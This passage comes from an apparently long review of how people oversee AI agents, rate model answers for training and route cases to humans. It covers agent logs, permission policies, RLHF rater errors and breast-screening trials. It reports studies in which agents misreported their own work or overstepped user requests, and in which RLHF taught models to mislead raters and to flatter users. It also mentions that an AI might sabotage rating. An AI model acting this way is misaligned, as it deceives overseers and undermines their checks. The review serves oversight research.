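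In a test with 48 people, checks placed this way reduced the time to finish a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This is good evidence that timing matters when agents make frequent mistakes. The researchers had in mind agents that failed most long tasks, and the same reasoning would call for fewer checks on a more reliable agent. The model also covers only how to save time on errors that people find, not how to deal with errors they overlook.

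### Reading the record

Someone who lets an agent work alone can review what it did afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington, reports three studies of how well this works. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who either used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, or reviewed its work.

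In the first study, people ran several tasks at once, including the aquarium question. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at it were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. An agent's record of its own work can contain the same mistakes as the work. Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the record that the agent had put three items in the basket, when there were only two.

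The second study compared three ways of summarising the record: a flowchart of the agent's process, a short text that linked each statement to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that the family didn't live in the state. People correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. These percentages are only a rough guide, because each display came with different tasks and only two wrong answers.

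When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable or that they would have done the same. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary record.

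| | Ordinary record | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Based on counts calculated from the published averages, the new display didn't help people recognise any more wrong answers, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer mistaken rejections. It seemed to make people faster when they recognised an error, but also more confident when they missed one. One possible reason is that the display put a green tick next to each requirement the agent had assessed as met, even when that assessment was wrong.

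With so few participants, the estimated effects on time and confidence are both imprecise. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life.

Listing the agent's assumptions still seems worthwhile. Participants praised it, and someone who reads only the final answer can't see assumptions such as the guessed ticket price. A designer could show the assumptions without the ticks and test whether people catch more errors.

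### Reviewing what is hard to undo

Since people can't review everything well, a common recommendation is to save their attention for certain actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes checks before actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, very uncertain, or likely to affect someone other than the user. Zhu and Cai want to widen an agent's authority only where there is evidence that people or systems can detect its failures and recover from them. Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) care about whether an action can be undone and whether it matches what they wanted, as well as whether it is allowed.

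The main argument for the rule is about the time review takes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, reading a request takes 10 seconds, and reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did. Reviewing every action then takes about 20 hours for each harmful action stopped. That time is worth spending to avoid losing a customer database, but not to prevent harm that takes an hour to repair.

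Irreversible actions are also rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every harmful action were irreversible, reviewing only the irreversible ones would cut the 20 hours to about 10 minutes. However, an AI model classified the actions, each in isolation, so it would have missed harm that builds up over several steps.

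The rule doesn't necessarily make people better at catching errors, even though it makes each error more worth catching. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so showing people fewer requests to prevent fatigue would leave most of the problem unsolved.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides a more direct test. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only 10, including all 7 excessive ones, because an AI model had approved the rest. The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and the second 53.9%. Reviewing fewer actions therefore did not visibly improve vigilance, although 18 may be too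 few to tire anyone.

The people who had to approve or reject each action didn't treat irreversibility as a reason for extra caution. They were as likely to let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet as to let it buy $12 travel insurance (12 of 34 in both cases). They were most reluctant to let it post publicly that the user was travelling (7 of 34 allowed it), and nearly all let it phone the airport (30 of 34). Approving something the user hadn't asked for isn't always a mistake, since many people would welcome the phone call.

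A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions, and overall they blocked only about 40%. Requiring approval for irreversible actions could fail in the same way, because it postpones the decision without making it easier.

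Someone also has to decide which actions the rule covers. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Yan had an AI model sort software tools by their consequences, and a simulated ban on one kind of action missed 14% of the tools it should have covered. Many published designs don't specify the coverage clearly. Of the 63 papers and documents examined in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, only 6 made clear where the checks were, and only 2 clearly described how to recover from a wrong action.

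The case for reviewing ambiguous actions is different, because the user often knows whether the action is what they wanted. When Anthropic examined the real actions that its classifier had missed, it found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user could just state. Asking "Did you want me to delete the shared copies as well?" is probably a better use of a person's attention than displaying a command and asking whether to run it, though the available experiments don't compare the two.

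### Do people review the code that agents write?

Programmers usually submit their work as a *pull request*, a proposed change that someone can review before it becomes part of the project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from AI agents in public projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI tools, and 16% were reviewed with a person taking part. The developers who directed the agents may have read some of the other 84% before submitting them.

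The figure is low partly because of which projects use agents. In projects that also had human-written changes, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. But about a quarter of their comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% of their comments on human work. Counting human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate AI-written code.

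People may take longer to review AI-generated code than human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. Over 95% of comments from AI reviewers concerned defects or improvements, while human reviewers also discussed testing, asked for explanations and shared knowledge. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and only 16.6% of those from AI. This suggests that human reviewers contribute something that AI reviewers don't, though adopting a suggestion doesn't prove that it was right.

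Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, in which 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they say. Those followed by Yu and colleagues requested changes in 11.2% of their earliest reviews of AI code and 5.6% of their latest, although better code could explain some of that drop.

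None of these studies counted the faults that reviewers missed. The closest evidence is an experiment by Singh and others, described by Rahman and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. The code varied in complexity, and a label named either a person or an AI as the author. The label made no clear difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. If the same is true of whole pull requests, having an agent submit its work in smaller pieces could help reviewers more than reminding them that an AI wrote it.

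## Which qualities of an AI's answer can human raters judge for training?

When people rate a language model's answers for training, their mistakes can affect every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas a programmer who accepts a faulty change harms one project.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Reward models commonly link scores to choices like this:

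chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Raters have an even chance of choosing either of two answers with equal scores, and a 73% chance of choosing an answer that leads by one point. If they choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 60% of the time, the confident answer scores about 0.4 points higher. Training pushes the language model towards higher-scoring answers, so a slight preference among raters can make the model strongly favour the same kind of answer.

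Raters' mistakes harm training most when they are repeatedly made in the same direction, and these mistakes depend on which quality of the answer raters are judging. Occasional random choices do less harm. They shrink the better answer's lead, but with enough comparisons it still scores higher.

### A confident tone hides errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers look for ten kinds of error in AI answers and another group rate the answers' overall quality. Workers agreed closely on whether an answer refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). Refusals lowered the overall ratings most, and factual errors much less. Workers also marked more factual errors in answers to a different question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

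In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models answer cautiously or assertively. They checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate how many actually contained factual errors.

| Style of answer | Workers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

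Assertive answers contained the most errors, and workers marked the fewest in them. Even if every answer they marked was wrong, they would have caught only about 9% of the wrong assertive answers, compared with 21% of the wrong ordinary answers and 57% of the wrong cautious ones. These rates are rough, and the researchers acknowledge that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. The instructions told workers to look facts up, but they were paid 60p for two answers, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on both.

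The models in that study are now very old, but newer studies also find that tone matters. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that confident wording cut the odds of people noticing a flaw in an AI's reasoning by about 39%, which would lower a 50% detection rate to 38%. Their reported trust in the AI hardly changed, so they may not have noticed the wording's effect on them. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible.

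Models can also be more persuasive than people. By one measure in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz followed an AI persuader 67.5% of the time and a human persuader 58.7% of the time.

Developers might get slightly better ratings if the rating form asked about the facts before asking which answer is better. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers who had first looked for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely.

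### Does training on ratings make errors harder to spot?

If raters miss persuasive errors, training could teach a model to make them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small, now outdated models. The researchers gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to judge each answer about a long story. They gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

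| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the answers were correct. The trained models invented more convincing evidence about the stories. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests reviewers tended to try.

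Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models for the story questions never received the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding good. The language model received so little of each story that it couldn't have worked out the answer in 86 to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

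They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human judgements. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate. Even so, the original experiment mostly shows what happens when the reward depends on an argument that the training has no way to check. People given three minutes approved many more wrong answers from a model trained that way, but ordinary training may not have the same effect.

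*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more evidence that training on ratings can reward the wrong thing. In that study, the training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but on one test it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

Flattery is a more familiar example. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes research by Sharma and others in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that released systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on users' reactions, which can differ from the judgements of people hired to rate answers.

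### Raters with better tools

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much raters' choices improved a reward model that started with an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What the raters had | Score after training on their choices |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what to look for | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a way to run code | 74.2 |

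The first gain means little, because the batches of data could account for a difference of up to 0.6 points. The last gain is much larger. Raters had to search for facts and have an AI run any code, but they made the final decision themselves. In a related test, letting AI models select the data without human guidance added only 0.1 points, though current models would probably do better.

This suggests that people can usefully judge facts and code if they have the means to check them. It also fits what Jain and colleagues found about showing people evidence when they check facts.

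### Written principles for harmlessness

Developers can also use different judges for different qualities. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic kept human ratings only for helpfulness. For harmfulness, they wrote a short list of principles and had an AI model judge which of two answers followed them better.

Developers can change the principles without collecting new human ratings. Suppose a model has learned to refuse every question about medicines because raters marked answers to them as risky. Developers could rewrite the relevant principle and have the AI judge the comparisons again. Anyone can also read the principles, whereas it is hard to tell what overall standard thousands of separate ratings reflect.

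People still decide what counts as harm, but they do it once, by setting a general rule. If the AI misreads a vague principle, it may repeat the mistake in every comparison, whereas different raters' mistakes would at least partly cancel out. A person should therefore still check a sample of the AI's judgements, especially on cases that the people who wrote the principles didn't have in mind.

### AI critics for code

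To judge code, an AI can look for bugs and a person can decide which ones are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to write critiques. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in AI-written code, then compared the model with other contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review.

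The critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs, but it also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than the critic. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Reviewing a critic's comments seems a good use of a person's time, because checking whether a particular line contains a bug is usually easier than searching a whole program for one.

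McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of flawless answers to a similar degree. This comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Raters can also believe a problem that the critic invented. The researchers did not test whether the better ratings produced a better model.

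### Sending only some comparisons to people

Much of the human effort in rating goes into comparisons that an AI would have got right. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to find the others:

1. GPT-4o chose the better answer in every comparison.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices.
3. They looked for comparisons in which the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice barely higher than the other answer, or lower. These were the likely mistakes.
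4. They used human labels for some of these, reversed the choices that looked most clearly wrong, and trained the reward model again.

After several rounds, using only 6% of the human labels, the reward model agreed with human choices between chatbot answers 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. For summaries, using 7% of the labels, it agreed 88.0% of the time, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen comparisons helped only slightly.

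These gains are far larger than those from the routing that Shi and colleagues tested, but the task was also easier, because Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues took human labels from existing datasets and counted them as correct. By that standard, a person can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. If the original raters preferred confident errors, this method would reproduce their preference at a lower cost.

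### How well do graders agree?

If two experts often disagree about a quality, a single expert's rating of it is a poor guide for training. Experts agree most on factual criteria, such as the calculated values and required fields they checked for *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks. They agree less on which answer is better overall. Experts made this kind of comparison between pieces of professional work for *GDPval* (2025) and between research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026).

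Many developers now use *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. *PRBench* (2025) used them to grade professional reasoning. *MeditronFO* (2026) and *JHealthBench-L* (2026) compared AI graders with physicians on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. In the table, a kappa or F1 score of 1 is perfect.

| What the graders judged | People with people | AI with people |
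| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual criteria (*MKA*) | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Better professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 66% |
| Better research report (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*) | 71.4% | 65.7% |
| Professional reasoning, by rubric (*PRBench*) | kappa 0.59 | kappa 0.61 |
| Health answers, by rubric (*MeditronFO*) | F1 0.67 | F1 0.70 |
| Health answers, 52 cases (*JHealthBench-L*) | F1 0.73 | F1 0.67 |

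On professional reasoning, AI graders agreed with experts about as much as experts agreed with each other. On health answers, the AI graders' agreement with experts was slightly higher than agreement among experts in the larger test and lower in the smaller one. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that replacing one human rater of student answers with an AI did not lower agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. But in *ResearchRubrics* (2025), AI graders were at least 12 points below the best human agreement. That study also found that marking each criterion as met or not met, without partial credit, raised agreement by about 20 points.

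*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit for a model trained on their choices. If their disagreements are random mistakes, the limit is higher. Suppose two experts each pick the better report 83% of the time, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 72%

A perfect judge would agree with each physician 83% of the time. An AI that agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other may therefore be more accurate than a typical physician, or it may have learned the mistakes that physicians share. Agreement scores don't show which explanation is right.

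A grader's consistency can mislead in the same way. In *Rubricon* (2026), an AI grader gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, which means its verdicts had very little noise. But a grader that was fooled by a confident tone every time would be just as consistent, and it would be worse for training than an erratic one.

A total score can also hide the qualities on which graders disagree. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored AI essays about 18 points higher out of 100 than student essays. The AI essays did better on formal features and organisation, while the student essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing. The readers agreed only weakly on those two qualities. The result is tentative because there were only six student essays, but training a model on the total score would do little to improve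 its phrasing.

### When the rater's view helps define the right answer

Raters can be wrong about facts, such as a date or a bug in code, but their preferences are part of what makes an answer good for them. If someone prefers blunt advice to gentle advice, an AI grader can only try to predict that preference. This is a strong reason to ask people about tone, level of detail and which risks they would accept.

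Raters have to be suited to what they are judging, though. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, lay raters were wrong more often than right about which of two replies a user had preferred. Raters may also differ from the people who will use the model. Hosking and colleagues recruited only native English speakers, which makes sense for judging English grammar but not for judging what people around the world find offensive.

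Experts don't necessarily settle such questions. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate. It attributes this to different clinical philosophies, which averaging the psychiatrists' scores cannot reconcile. If 60% of raters prefer one approach and 40% another, a single reward model will score the first higher, and training will teach the language model to use it with everyone. Hiring more raters from the same population would only make that outcome more certain.

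Raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than their values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether ratings always express a preference. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (58.6%).

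Asking raters the same question twice could help developers decide how to handle disagreement. If raters repeat their own choices but differ from one another, they probably have different tastes or values, and developers could let users choose between styles. If raters often reverse their own choices, developers could discard slight preferences and keep strong ones, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did when testing its models. Neither step would correct a strong, stable preference for a false answer, so raters still need a separate question about the facts and a way to check them.

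## Can a system pick out the cases that need a person?

Routing each case to either the AI or a person worked well for Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, but they counted every human label as correct. In ordinary work people make mistakes too, so the system has to find cases on which a person does better than the AI:

change in accuracy = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

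Suppose an AI system transcribes museum labels and sends a curator the 20% for which its confidence is lowest. If the AI would have got 60% of those right and the curator gets 80% right, overall accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If the labels are so faded that the curator also gets only 60% right, the AI's low confidence was justified, but sending them to the curator would not improve accuracy.

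### Setting a threshold

Most routing relies on the AI's confidence. A team can set it up in four steps:

1. Estimate how confident the AI is in each answer. It can state a percentage, or it can answer the same question many times while the team counts how often the answers agree.
2. Calibrate the estimates by comparing them with results. If the AI is right on only 80% of the answers to which it gives 95% confidence, the team should read 95% as 80%.
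3. Choose a threshold. People and the AI both answer a sample of cases that the AI did not see in training, and the team looks for the level of confidence below which people are more accurate.
4. Try the threshold on further cases that played no part in choosing it. A threshold that did best on one set of cases probably owes some of its success to luck.

After that, the AI handles every case above the threshold and people handle the rest.

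To pick out the cases that need a person, an AI has to be well calibrated and also report lower confidence on the answers it gets wrong. An AI that is right 88% of the time and reports 88% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to send.

### Two kinds of routing

In *selective prediction*, the AI abstains whenever its confidence is too low, and the case goes to a person whether or not that person is likely to do better. In *learning to defer*, the rule also estimates how likely the person is to be right on each case. The two can disagree, as in this invented example with the tax tool and a threshold of 75%:

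| Decision | Tool's chance of being right | Householder's chance | Selective prediction | Learning to defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading a faded receipt | 60% | 50% | Householder | Tool |
| Splitting the phone bill between business and private use | 85% | 97% | Tool | Householder |

Learning to defer makes the better choice in both rows, but only if its estimates of the householder's ability are good. Developers need a record of people's answers on similar cases to make those estimates. Jain and colleagues point out that standard methods also treat a person's ability as fixed, although people improve with practice and respond to the help they get.

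### Routing sentences to fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Their AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with it.

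The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. A group of 475 online raters, working without the AI, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with five or six ratings per sentence. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.)

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people did better, with 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using their majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the others gives:

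280 ÷ 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

That raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain. But the gain amounts to about 30 sentences, and each one took roughly two hours of human work at the raters' average speed.

The researchers chose the threshold using the same 1,918 sentences, so the gain is probably a little overstated. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because a range of thresholds below 74% also improved on the AI alone.

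### Help for the people who get the hard cases

The AI does badly on the cases it sends to people, so there is reason to doubt that it is a good assistant for them. Jain and colleagues compared an unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output. Three of these conditions show the pattern. The figures are for individual raters on the 280 sentences, and the 45% is calculated from the other results in its row.

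| What raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Search results and quotations also helped when it was right, without doing measurable harm when it was wrong.

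A likely explanation is that a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations came word for word from websites, and raters had to work out what the quotations implied. A rater who also sees an argument and a verdict can simply accept them. Showing the overall verdict without reasons or a confidence score did not cause statistically significant over-reliance, which suggests that the supporting material made the verdict more persuasive.

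The researchers told raters in several places that the AI's output could be misleading, but the warnings didn't solve the problem. They also offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts relied on them just as much. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow wrong advice in experiments only because nothing is at stake, although losing a bonus is a much smaller worry than harming a patient.

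Another group saw two arguments from the AI, one for each verdict. These participants didn't over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than the unassisted group. The arguments were long, so participants may not have read them.

The researchers needed more ratings per sentence to use a majority vote, so they repeated the version with search results and quotations and let earlier participants take part again. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice. In a later round, unassisted raters were individually right on 74.1% of the same sentences, almost as many as the 75.1% for raters with search results and quotations in the repeat.

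By that later round, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, probably because practised raters could find the same evidence themselves. Showing them everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. This makes sense, because someone who can already check a claim gains less from a right verdict but can still be misled by a wrong one.

Routing still worked when practised raters had no assistance, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. An organisation that routes cases to people should therefore keep testing whether its assistant still helps them, especially since every form of help in these experiments slowed raters down.

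### Errors that never reach a person

The AI fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences above the threshold, which did not go to raters. So even if the raters had judged all 280 of their sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have risen to only 93.5%.

Raising the threshold would send people more of these errors, but also many right answers. Above 62% confidence, the AI was right about 92% of the time, and the raters would have introduced more errors than they corrected.

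Routing can also fail because the AI's confidence doesn't predict the errors that matter most. In the two 2026 benchmark studies, where routing gained little or nothing overall, the AI's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes about deception. Jain and colleagues note that a capable enough AI might even sabotage the rating process, which would make its reported confidence useless.

Cases can also be routed to a person on grounds other than the tool's confidence. Jain and colleagues observe that any way of finding a group of cases on which people do better than the AI would raise accuracy. A household could review every deduction above £500, or every expense that depends on who used something, however sure the tool is. Rules like these can catch errors the tool is confident about, if somebody knows where to expect them.

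### Sorting breast scans

Breast screening is the best field test of routing so far. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every *mammogram* (breast X-ray), although very few of the women have cancer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more.

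The AI's score therefore decided where the second human check went, but a person still read every scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported how many cancers the radiologists found at each level among the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
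| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

At 50 scans an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading low-risk scans for each cancer found. Two radiologists reading the highest-risk scans would spend about half an hour in total per cancer. The 100-hour figure may be slightly too high, because the radiologists knew the risk scores and may have looked less carefully at low-risk scans.

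In the full trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other. The AI group required 44.2% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

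Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of *interval cancers*, which screening did not detect and which doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, give the final result:

| | AI-supported | Ordinary double reading |
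| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and they did. Their best estimate is a 12% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. This is strong evidence that the hospital could safely drop the second reading for most scans if it also gave radiologists the AI's scores and marks. The result does not show what sorting the scans would achieve alone. Removing second readings can't find extra cancers, so the improvement presumably came from the scores and marks.

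All the readings were done at one Swedish unit, mostly by experienced radiologists, so a unit with less experienced staff might not do as well.

### Could nobody read the low-risk scans?

The German PRAIM study gives some idea of what would happen if radiologists stopped reading scans the AI tags as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 462,000 women at 12 sites. The AI tagged 57% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. The developers had set the thresholds for both labels on separate, older scans, aiming for 60% and 1.5%, so the thresholds carried over well to the new scans.

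If a radiologist using the AI judged a scan normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert prompting a second look. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of the 2,233 such cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests.

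In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 scans as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Without a human check on those scans, the programme would have missed the 20 cancers at that screening, and 1,885 women would have avoided a recall that found no cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that, even so, detection would have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, with 15% fewer recalls and less than half the reading.

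The human check on these scans therefore corrected some AI errors but led to about 94 unnecessary recalls for each cancer found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary recall, and on what else the radiologists could do with the time. Some of the 20 cancers might also have been found at the next screening, with little harm from the delay.

The "normal" tag may have weakened the radiologists' check. Radiologists in the AI group found cancer in about 1 in 7,700 scans tagged as normal. Those who read without the AI software found cancer in about 1 in 4,300 scans that the AI had given the same tag. The difference rests on only 45 cancers, so chance could almost account for it, and the groups may have differed in other ways. But the difference is what we would expect if the tag made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds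 on tagged scans and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert.

PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the "normal" scans with it and switched to other software for the rest, so the researchers had to change their analysis. Some of the researchers also work for Vara, the company that makes the AI. The researchers planned to study interval cancers in a later follow-up. That follow-up matters a great deal because the 20 cancers include only those a radiologist noticed.

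Confident misses may be hard to eliminate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the AI version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Lång and colleagues cite research in which only 20 to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous scan, so many may not be recognisable at all.

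There is no agreement yet on how many scans to leave without a human reader. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of different designs, found that the share set aside as very low risk ranged from 20% to 70%. An English trial called EDITH should provide more evidence. According to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026), it began in November 2026 and involves nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment is under way.

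### Testing whether experts know something extra

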